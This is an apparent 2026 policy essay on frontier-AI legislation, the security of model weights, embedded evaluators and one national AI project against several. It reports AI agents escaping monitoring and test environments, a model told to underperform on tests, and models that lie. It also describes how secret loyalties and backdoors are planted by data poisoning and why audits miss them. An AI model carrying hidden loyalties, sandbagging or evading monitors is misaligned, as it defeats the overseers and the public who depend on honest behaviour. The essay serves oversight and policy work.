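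Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This is plausible, because in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable with a single letter, without first having to convince a judge. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible and has promoted them since June. Officials might abuse a vague power to block releases, so there is a reasonable case for strict limits on them. But a quick appeal after an emergency order would be a safer limit than making officials win in court before they can act.

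Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed something much closer to government control of standards. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) describes standards that NIST would write and regularly update. A developer couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met them. The standards would cover agents that escape secure test environments, as OpenAI's did, and would include special ones for open-source models. An audit before release is especially valuable for open-source models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

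*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November document that names no author, deals more directly with theft. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as officials already do with nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Each level would require certain safeguards. Federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards match the danger and protect the model "from theft and misuse".

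A regulator would have to connect these hazard levels to RAND's security levels. For example, it might require SL3 for a model that could help a criminal gang attack a hospital, and SL4 for one that could disable a power grid. This would spare a start-up with a harmless model from rules it couldn't afford to follow. But a company has to build its defences before it knows how capable the finished model will be, so a sensible rule would base the security level on the most capable model the training run could plausibly produce.

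The framework also calls for stricter rules for military AI. Developers would have to assess the risks, have independent testers examine the models, and report known dangers and serious incidents to the government. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the harm. According to the framework, legal protections designed for makers of ordinary weapons can currently shield AI companies from liability, even for risks they should have foreseen.

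### The argument over federal and state rules

The White House prefers voluntary terms because it thinks heavy regulation could endanger America's lead in AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported the White House's scepticism about strict requirements in June, days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

Voluntary terms can also take effect faster. The SI Force has asked companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, while most of the SAFE AI Act couldn't take effect until the second half of 2028 even if Congress passed it early next year. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, and the administration's binding order against Anthropic in June suggests that even its officials don't think cooperation is always enough.

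Many companies would accept a federal law if it replaced state laws. TechNet, an association of technology executives, welcomed the July version of FRONTIER by calling for a federal framework on national security risks. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quoted a supporter who contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) insists that a federal law has to replace state rules, arguing that the country's experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork is costly and confusing.

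Overriding state laws in this way is called pre-emption. How much it would help a company depends on how the state laws differ. If California gives a company 15 days to report an incident and New York gives it 72 hours, the company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, which takes little more work than obeying New York alone. Compliance becomes much harder when laws conflict, for example if one state required a company to publish something another told it to keep secret, or when dozens of states each want a separate audit. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that the burden on frontier developers is still modest, but it could grow quickly if more states pass different rules.

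Pre-emption also harms the public more when the federal law is weak. The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of models for three years and given CAISI $100 million a year to write standards that companies could ignore. Large developers would still have had to write and follow their own safety plans and report incidents. If that pre-emption had begun on 1 January 2027, it would have lasted until the end of 2029 and delayed Illinois's compulsory audits by two years. LawAI judged the pre-emption so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the idea had already drawn significant opposition to Trahan.

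Its supporters then began to offer more in return. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports at frontier developers, but it added the emergency powers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have made companies legally responsible for taking reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, although the company has told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

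On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups, ranging from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose such a bargain (ARI 2026). They want the government, not the companies, to write binding safety standards. They also want compulsory, independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further. They argue that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

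The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all of these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the demand on state law, but it sets no binding federal standards, so it falls short of the letter's main request. How far MONITOR would satisfy the coalition depends on what a company has to show to get approval, since a licence with low requirements would be a weak standard.

As of December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Leaving state laws in place makes the bills more attractive to safety advocates but removes the main thing the industry hoped to gain from a federal law. If the sponsors need more Republican votes, or the president's signature, they will probably have to offer to override state laws. The override should then cover only the subjects on which the federal rules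 are at least as strict as the strictest state's, and it should begin when those rules take effect. If it took effect on signing and the federal duties began 18 months later, there would be hardly any rules in the meantime.

### What a company could still do with its own model

Some of these provisions, such as the duty to report stolen weights and the examiners' checks for protection against theft, defend a model mainly from outsiders. Fenwick could comply with both and still use its model however it liked.

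Others would restrict Fenwick itself. It would have to let evaluators test a model before its own staff used it, keep humans involved in its research, and stop when the Commerce Secretary ordered it to. It would also need a licence to sell a model. If Congress granted these powers, frontier AI would remain in private hands, but the owners would have much less freedom than under California's law.

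Even these restrictions mostly address the danger that a model will do something its developer didn't want, or that a customer will misuse it. They work less well when the danger comes from the people running the company. Suppose Fenwick's model passes every test for biological weapons and hacking, and Fenwick's chief executive then uses it against competitors and regulators instead of selling it. A rule requiring human oversight wouldn't obviously prevent this, since the chief executive would be overseeing the model closely. Liability for unintended actions wouldn't apply, because the executive intended these. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have no ground to intervene, because the model would still be obeying its developer.

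The November framework would place federal examiners on the premises but limit them to national security and keep them out of "business decisions". That limit is a sensible way to keep officials from meddling with what a chatbot tells people, but it could also prevent an examiner from asking why Fenwick had kept its best model for itself.

FRONTIER's register would show the government who owns a company, but not who instructs its models. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would probably help more. They would know that the unreleased model existed, because Fenwick couldn't use it internally until they had tested it. To help stop the chief executive's plans, they would also need access to records of what Fenwick's leaders asked the model to do, and the right to report what they found to someone who could intervene.

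## Whether a secure company is a safe one to leave in control

Fenwick, the invented developer, could obey most of the bills before Congress while its chief executive used an unreleased model against competitors and regulators. Critics of the security approach can go further and argue that strict security rules would make this danger worse:

1. Strong security keeps outsiders away from the model.
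2. The people who run the company still have full use of it.
3. The better the security, the more exclusive that use becomes.
4. So a law that requires better security gives those people more power over everyone else.

### Does security make control more exclusive?

Strong security mostly keeps outsiders away, especially from models that a company never sells. A rival needs a model's answers to distil it, so it can't distil a model that only Fenwick's staff can use.

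Security keeps outsiders out, but it also leaves full use of the model to a few insiders and so moves power upwards inside the company. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and would stop most researchers from reading them directly. These limits take a good deal of freedom from ordinary engineers but very little from the executives who decide who gets access.

The claim about exclusivity is too strong, because RAND's measures restrict copying a model but not using it. Fenwick could keep its weights in a sealed device and sell the model's answers to anyone, and its leaders would then have little that its customers didn't have. The leaders would have exclusive use only if they decided to withhold the model.

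Strict security could still encourage a company to withhold its best model. The cap on outgoing data that RAND suggests for SL4 would be a heavy burden on a popular chatbot but a light one on a model used only inside the company. If the law imposed that cap on Fenwick's best model, Fenwick might find it cheaper not to sell it. Security could also serve as a respectable excuse for restricting access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, warns that chief executives or officials could demand sole access to the strongest systems "on security or productivity grounds".

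Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks something like this is already happening. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he complains that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. The policy had a security purpose, since US agencies recommend a similar tactic against distillers. But it also protected Anthropic from competition, and outsiders could not tell which purpose mattered more.

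Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons, with frontier-scale computing and access to the best models, so that scientists don't have to join a secretive company to do important work. He accepts that misuse is a real danger and that a commons could not match the companies' budgets. Forethought would share AI abilities more selectively. It argues that the risk of a coup is greatest when one actor alone holds a dangerous ability, but that publishing the ability would help terrorists and hostile states. Giving it to several trusted groups that watch one another reduces both risks. On this view, skill at strategy should usually spread widely, hacking ability should go first to people defending important systems, and several government bodies should oversee military research.

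Weaker security would be a poor way to reduce exclusivity. If a foreign intelligence service stole Fenwick's model, Fenwick's chief executive would no longer be the only person with it, but the public would be no better able to restrain either of them. The argument about exclusivity is instead a good reason for a security law to include rules about access to models.

### When leaders no longer need other people

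Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or report it. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint by replacing them. An AI workforce could obey one person openly, which Forethought calls "singular loyalty", or appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else.

Suppose Fenwick's chief executive has an illegitimate plan that needs 100 engineers, and each engineer has a 5 percent chance of refusing and telling somebody. The chance that nobody does so is

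0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent.

If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, it is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent.

Cutting the number of people with access from 100 to 20, an ordinary security measure, makes theft less likely but raises the chance that everyone keeps quiet to about 36 percent. People influence one another, so the real numbers would differ, but the effect should be in the same direction. Banerjee and Aarne notice a similar problem with dividing up the teams that filter training data, which hides the full process from a spy but concentrates power in the few researchers who know all of it.

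In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but management persuades the company that this would hurt productivity. Giving the next model a hidden loyalty to the chief executive may not be illegal, so the system would do it if asked, and only the chief executive would need to know. Each model could then pass the loyalty to its successor, until the government or the armed forces bought a model that had it.

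Sole access to a very capable model would help in other ways. The model could plan a political campaign, find gaps in the constitution or break into military systems. Its owner could also tell it to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it. The model could also supply an enormous amount of labour. An AI system can work 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a person. Forethought estimates that a project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI then needed no more computation than a human brain, which is a large assumption.

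Forethought said in April 2025 that all this required AI far beyond what existed then. It also thought that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult, because it would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. That protection weakens as AI does more of the work. According to a summary by White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that on tasks with a clearly defined goal, the company's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between early 2024 and late 2025. METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up comes from using AI in research.

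Anthropic may still need its researchers. A military coup would also require armed forces that had handed many of their weapons to AI, or a secret private arsenal, and both seem much further away. But a chief executive who used an unmatched model to win lobbying battles, lawsuits and elections would need neither. That abuse seems the nearer danger, and it might be legal.

### Finding out whom a model serves

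Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. The word "secret" covers hidden changes that the chief executive ordered, which California's clause on unauthorised changes probably misses.

Some attacks on integrity are sabotage, which makes a model less capable and usually shows up in performance tests. Others make the model work for the attacker. The simplest of these is a political slant, which testers can find by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger and looks for chances to help the attacker without being detected. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time could not yet do this, but might be able to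 soon.

An attacker needs surprisingly little poisoned training data to create a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic's researchers in which 250 documents were enough, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. They then assume that the same number would work on a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens. At 1,150 tokens each, the documents contain

250 × 1,150 = 287,500 tokens.

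If a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poison, the attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, or about 288 million tokens. That would still be only three in every million training tokens. An outsider could plant them on public websites and hope the company collected them. An insider could put them straight into the private data that companies use in later stages of training and may check less carefully.

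Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence. A company should secure its training systems, audit its data, examine the finished model, and restrict and monitor the model in use in case the earlier checks have failed.

Securing the systems includes checking that nobody has replaced an approved model with a doctored one. The company can calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and compare it with the hash of the model in use. But if the approved model already had a hidden loyalty, the hashes will still match. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare. Banerjee and Aarne want research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

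Asking a model questions will probably miss a well-hidden loyalty. Studying its weights and internal activity can often reveal backdoors that questioning misses, but it takes more skill and access. Auditing the training data can also fail. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how they poisoned the data and what behaviour to look for.

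For these reasons, Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and its change history, as well as the model. Even then, a company far ahead of everyone else might hide a loyalty that its auditors' weaker tools couldn't find. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four kinds of defence underdeveloped, so no company could yet comply with a law that required it to prove its models had no hidden loyalties.

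### Which controls bind a chief executive

Many ordinary security measures also make it harder to tamper with a model, but they work much better against an engineer than against the head of the company.

| Measure | Effect on an engineer acting alone | Effect on a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access or a release | Needs an accomplice | Can choose the approvers or change the rule |
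| Logs that nobody can alter | Leaves evidence | Leaves evidence, but employees may be afraid to act on it |
| Separate teams for each stage of training | Controls only one stage | Directs every team |
| Fingerprints of approved models | Can't secretly swap the model | Can have the model altered before approval |
| Limits on copying weights | Can't easily take the model | Doesn't need a copy to use the model |

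Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and behaved differently on the road.

A control can bind a chief executive if it depends partly on someone the chief executive can't dismiss. For instance, Fenwick's independent directors might have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and an outside inspector could keep copies of the logs and fingerprints. Forethought wants security to hold against even the most senior insiders. It also wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI could do all of it, which would keep in place some of the people who could refuse.

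Models without safeguards are a particular problem because they would help with almost anything. Forethought suggests allowing access to them only through a monitored interface, or not training them at all. But researchers routinely fine-tune models, and any fine-tuning could remove the safeguards. Banning fine-tuning would stop much useful research, including safety research, so it is probably better to record it and have someone else review it.

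The security team's veto and the outside reporting channel in RAND's SL4 constrain leaders slightly, but neither would stop a chief executive from giving an improper instruction to a model he or she is entitled to use.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. METR sent six people, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that they have company equipment and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can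 require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say what kind of evidence was missing. A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, and on 4 December White refused to send it the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

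The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival would benefit from a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research. But the redacted evidence concerns how quickly a company may be pulling ahead, and outsiders need it to judge whether anyone can still keep the company in check. Letting a regulator read the full report in confidence would avoid most of this conflict. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

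The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He wrote before the October arrangement began, and METR's openness about the redactions counts in its favour. His point about authority is harder to answer, because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, needs the company's consent to work there.

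OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers four assessors, whose assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
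| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

These terms come from the companies' announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach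 a firm conclusion.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the limits affected its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it would also make it hard to publish a single engineer's warning about a secret project.

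Even limited access is much better than testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their work began. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

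The assignments at OpenAI are designed to find models that work against their developer. A model that carried out an improper instruction from the chief executive could pass every test. The assessors might find such an instruction in some of the records they see, but none of the four is specifically assigned to look for one.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was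 his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company needs to be able to punish real leaks, and a security standard would probably require it to. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could be true even if OpenAI was right about the policies, because employees who are unsure what the policies allow will probably say less.

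California's whistleblower law protects some reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority. METR is neither, so the law might not protect employees who talk to it. A law that put examiners inside companies should therefore specify what employees may tell them, so that employees know whether a conversation with an examiner is part of the job or a breach of security.

### The statement against Anthropic

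On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

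The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's position, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's models are secure. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy came first in SaferAI's scoring. A company can guard its models better than its rivals and still make decisions that others have good reason to oppose.

White wrote to the Commons committee two weeks after the statement and didn't mention it, but did address the charge of racing. White notes that Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, to keep humans involved. Anthropic says it has begun taking voluntary steps in that direction. A company may sincerely want a limit for everyone but be unwilling to slow down alone. This is a common reason for having a law, and it means that Anthropic's good intentions, even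 if genuine, can't replace one.

### How far rivals, courts, customers and the state can help

Competitors put some pressure on private companies. A rival with a similar model can expose a company's false claims, win away its customers and help the government check its work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy AI from several developers, so that one compromised model doesn't affect everything. But this protection works only while the leading companies are close in capability. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead becomes as large as a six-month lead used to be. Rivals also may not know how good a company's unreleased model is.

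Courts can punish fraud and theft, and the fear of prison probably deters some executives. But courts usually act after the harm is done, and they need evidence. It is also unclear which law someone would break by giving a model a hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne note that prosecutors might use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but nobody has tested it against an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

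Anthropic's reversal on worsening answers shows that customers and researchers can quickly change a company's behaviour once they know about it. But they never see most internal use, and a secret loyalty is designed to go unnoticed.

The company and the state each need some ability to say no to the other. The state has the most power, and in June 2026 the US government needed only one letter to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But officials can act only on what they know, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. Contracts can restrain officials too, since a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own.

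So these pressures are a reasonable safeguard against a company openly abusing its customers, but a weak one against secret internal use. New rules could also cover internal use. The draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would have government evaluators test a model before a company's own staff could use it.

### Duties that a security standard lacks

A law aimed at this danger would need several duties that have little to do with keeping thieves out. Most of them adapt Forethought's recommendations:

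- Tell the regulator promptly about any internal model that is much more capable than the company's public ones, including who can use it and how much computing power they get.
- Log every use of the strongest internal models, with no exemption for executives, and let an outside examiner read the logs.
- Require approval from someone outside the chief executive's control before anyone uses a version without safeguards.
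- Train models to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security, and show the regulator the rules that internal models follow.
- Have independent auditors look for secret loyalties before a model helps to build its successor or goes to the government, with access to the weights, training data and code.
- Keep human teams in charge of separate stages of development.
- Give examiners a legal right of access that the company can't withdraw, and protect employees who speak to them.
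- Share the strongest general abilities with several trusted outside groups within a fixed time.

Some of these duties would make theft a little easier, because every examiner and outside user is one more person who might leak something. The logs would also be valuable to spies, and they could give a hostile administration a detailed record of a company's plans, so it would be safer for examiners to report serious findings to more than one body. Forethought suggests including legislators from all the major parties.

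The logs and the outside approval are the best place to start, because they use familiar technology and would not slow most researchers down much. Audits for secret loyalties should begin soon too, but to improve the methods, since a clean result would as yet be only weak evidence that a model has no such loyalties.

Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many such protections. But most people who abuse power probably don't plan it years in advance. If Fenwick's chief executive had to persuade the board, silence an examiner and explain a gap in the logs before misusing the model, the temptation might never arise.

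## Several regulated companies or one government project

The risk that a chief executive will misuse a model counts against private ownership only if some other owner would be safer. If the US government took over Fenwick, the official who replaced its chief executive would have the same access to the model and also an army. Regulated private development therefore has to be compared with a specific alternative, such as a government project.

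People most often compare regulating several private companies with running a single national project. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The programme would race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

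A national project combines two choices that don't have to go together: how many organisations train frontier models, and who owns them. A government could own several competing laboratories, or it could license only one private company.

### What would change with a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one Western project with several. They define one project as a single organisation doing all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Companies that needed official permission for every training run would still count as several projects.

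With no domestic rival to beat, a single project would have less reason to skimp on safety. Forethought expects this benefit to be modest, because regulation could also slow the race between companies, and because competition sometimes makes companies safer. A company may look for flaws in a rival's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, or win customers with a more trustworthy product.

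The hope about customers has since weakened. In the LessWrong discussion of the note, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Aaron Scher pointed out that many people, including him, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. A co-author of the note agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would be much better.

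A single government project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. If the United States were six months ahead and gained another three by pooling all its chips in one project, it could pause for up to nine months to work on safety without losing its lead. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and gained four months, the American lead would shrink to five. A centralised project might also be slower and less inventive than competing companies, and officials who had promised to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

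Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise to find a secret loyalty in a rival's model and a motive to expose it, but a single project would have no competitors to do this. It could also sell its weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. It would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies would, because those companies would have to share the president's limited attention.

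The designers of a government project could build in some protections. Many companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But these protections would be policies that officials could reverse, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses customers whatever its managers prefer. Forethought hadn't seen a design that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

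The authors find the overall effect of centralising "very unclear", and their best guess is that it is "probably net bad". That guess depends partly on their estimate of a less than 10 percent chance that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks this much likelier could accept the same analysis and still prefer one project. The authors also think that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. This seems right, since a single project under close supervision could easily be safer than five companies under careless regulators.

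### Are several companies only as secure as the weakest?

Forethought's best guess also assumes that the government could either secure several projects or make them secure themselves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion disagreed, arguing that if several companies have equally dangerous models, overall security is only as good as the weakest company's, and more people could leak secrets.

Suppose there are four companies, each with a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is

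1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185, or 18.5 percent.

On this count, a single project is safer unless its own risk is above 18.5 percent, nearly four times that of one company.

An average risk of 5 percent can also include one company with very weak security. If three companies each have a 2 percent risk and a fourth has a 14 percent risk, the average is 5 percent and the chance of at least one theft is about 19 percent. Halving the risk at the three careful companies would reduce that chance only to about 17 percent, while bringing the careless one down to 2 percent would reduce it to about 8 percent. The larger effect of improving the weakest company is a good argument for a mandatory minimum standard, since voluntary schemes tend to attract companies that are already careful.

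Real companies' risks aren't independent, and a national project wouldn't face the same attackers or have the same defences as a private company. The table shows how the comparison changes under different invented assumptions.

| Assumption | At least one theft from four companies | Theft from one project |
|---|---|---|
| Every site has an independent 5 percent risk | 18.5% | 5% |
| Three points of each 5 percent come from a shared supplier | 10.8% | 5% |
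| The single project attracts attacks that triple its risk | 18.5% | 15% |
| Those attacks quadruple its risk | 18.5% | 20% |
| The state can cut the risk to 2 percent at one site, but only to 4 percent at each of four | 15.1% | 2% |
| The state can cut the risk to 2 percent at every site | 7.8% | 2% |

AI developers often share suppliers. Belfield notes that for many of the steps in making and running AI chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. If a flaw at one supplier would expose every developer, thefts tend to happen together, so fewer years have at least one theft than if the thefts were independent. A single government project would probably use the same suppliers and so have the same flaw. This narrows the gap between one project and four companies in the yearly chance of at least one theft, but a thief who found the flaw might get all four companies' models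 at once.

A national project would be a more tempting target than several companies. China might see it as a sign that the United States meant to dominate AI, and might therefore attack earlier and harder. The project would very likely be the target of one of the few top-priority operations that a leading state can run each year. It might also be larger than the companies it replaced. One of the note's authors imagines three companies with 100 employees each becoming a project with 1,000, which would give spies more people to bribe.

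Attackers can also concentrate their efforts when there is only one project. To account for this, Scher supposes that a determined attacker has a 50 percent chance of success against a single project but only 33 percent against each of three. The attacker's chance of getting at least one of the three models would still be 70 percent, so the single project would be safer even though it faces stronger attacks.

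It's much less certain how many sites the state could defend. SL5 probably needs help from intelligence agencies, which have a limited number of experts. One of the note's authors expects the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. Neither side of this exchange offers much evidence, and we would learn more from a pilot at two companies than from further argument.

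I expect one project to do better on theft alone, though by less than the first calculation suggests, partly because that calculation treats every theft as equally bad. Stealing the fourth-best model usually does less harm than stealing the best. Four companies would have the same total risk as one project at 5 percent if each cut its own risk to about 1.3 percent. But companies need only be secure enough for the danger their models pose, even if a single project would be more secure.

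The risk of theft also rises with the number of companies. If each company has an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 26.5 percent for six companies, 9.75 percent for two and 5 percent for one. Most of the reduction in risk comes from going from six companies to two, while going from two to one removes the only competitor. One of the note's authors later reached a similar view because he had become more worried about racing, writing that two projects are probably better than either one or six. A government that tried to bring this about would have to choose the two companies, which would be an enormous favour to them.

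### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest defence of private ownership under regulation in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In his model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. The host country regulates the companies and can block a dangerous product or stop development until they meet safety and security standards. It also promises not to nationalise them or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom thinks the current system already roughly resembles this, so his proposal is partly an argument for keeping it.

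He has three main reasons. Property law is old and well tested, unlike an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership gives powerful people everywhere a personal reason to oppose a seizure, and gives rival countries a share of the gains. The model is also close to what already exists, so it has a realistic chance of being adopted even if AGI arrives soon. Bostrom adds that, unlike a Manhattan Project, the model would create a kind of "dual veto", in which the company and the government both have significant power. He thinks this may make an extreme concentration of power less likely than in a project run by the security services.

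He also argues that the model is fairer than nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is very unequal but slightly less so.

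This comparison says more about profits than about control. Bostrom suggests that different classes of shares could carry different numbers of votes and, purely as an illustration, gives one class 1,000 votes per share. If 1 percent of the shares were in that class and the other 99 percent had one vote each, the holders of the 1 percent would have

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91 percent

of the votes. Bostrom wants voting rights to be widely spread too, but he also suggests giving the most powerful shares to founders and other key parties. Millions of people could then share Fenwick's profits without being able to dismiss its chief executive. Open investment wouldn't replace the rules on internal use that restrain a company's leaders.

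Bostrom is frank about several other weaknesses:

- People in poor countries would have very little influence, though charities or their governments could buy shares for them.
- Regulation might be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. He compares it to running a military campaign by issuing regulations, and suggests putting officials inside the company or forming a partnership with the state.
- A company with huge profits and few employees would be a tempting target for seizure.
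- China and other rivals might still build their own AGI, because they would fear that the United States would refuse to sell them the best systems.

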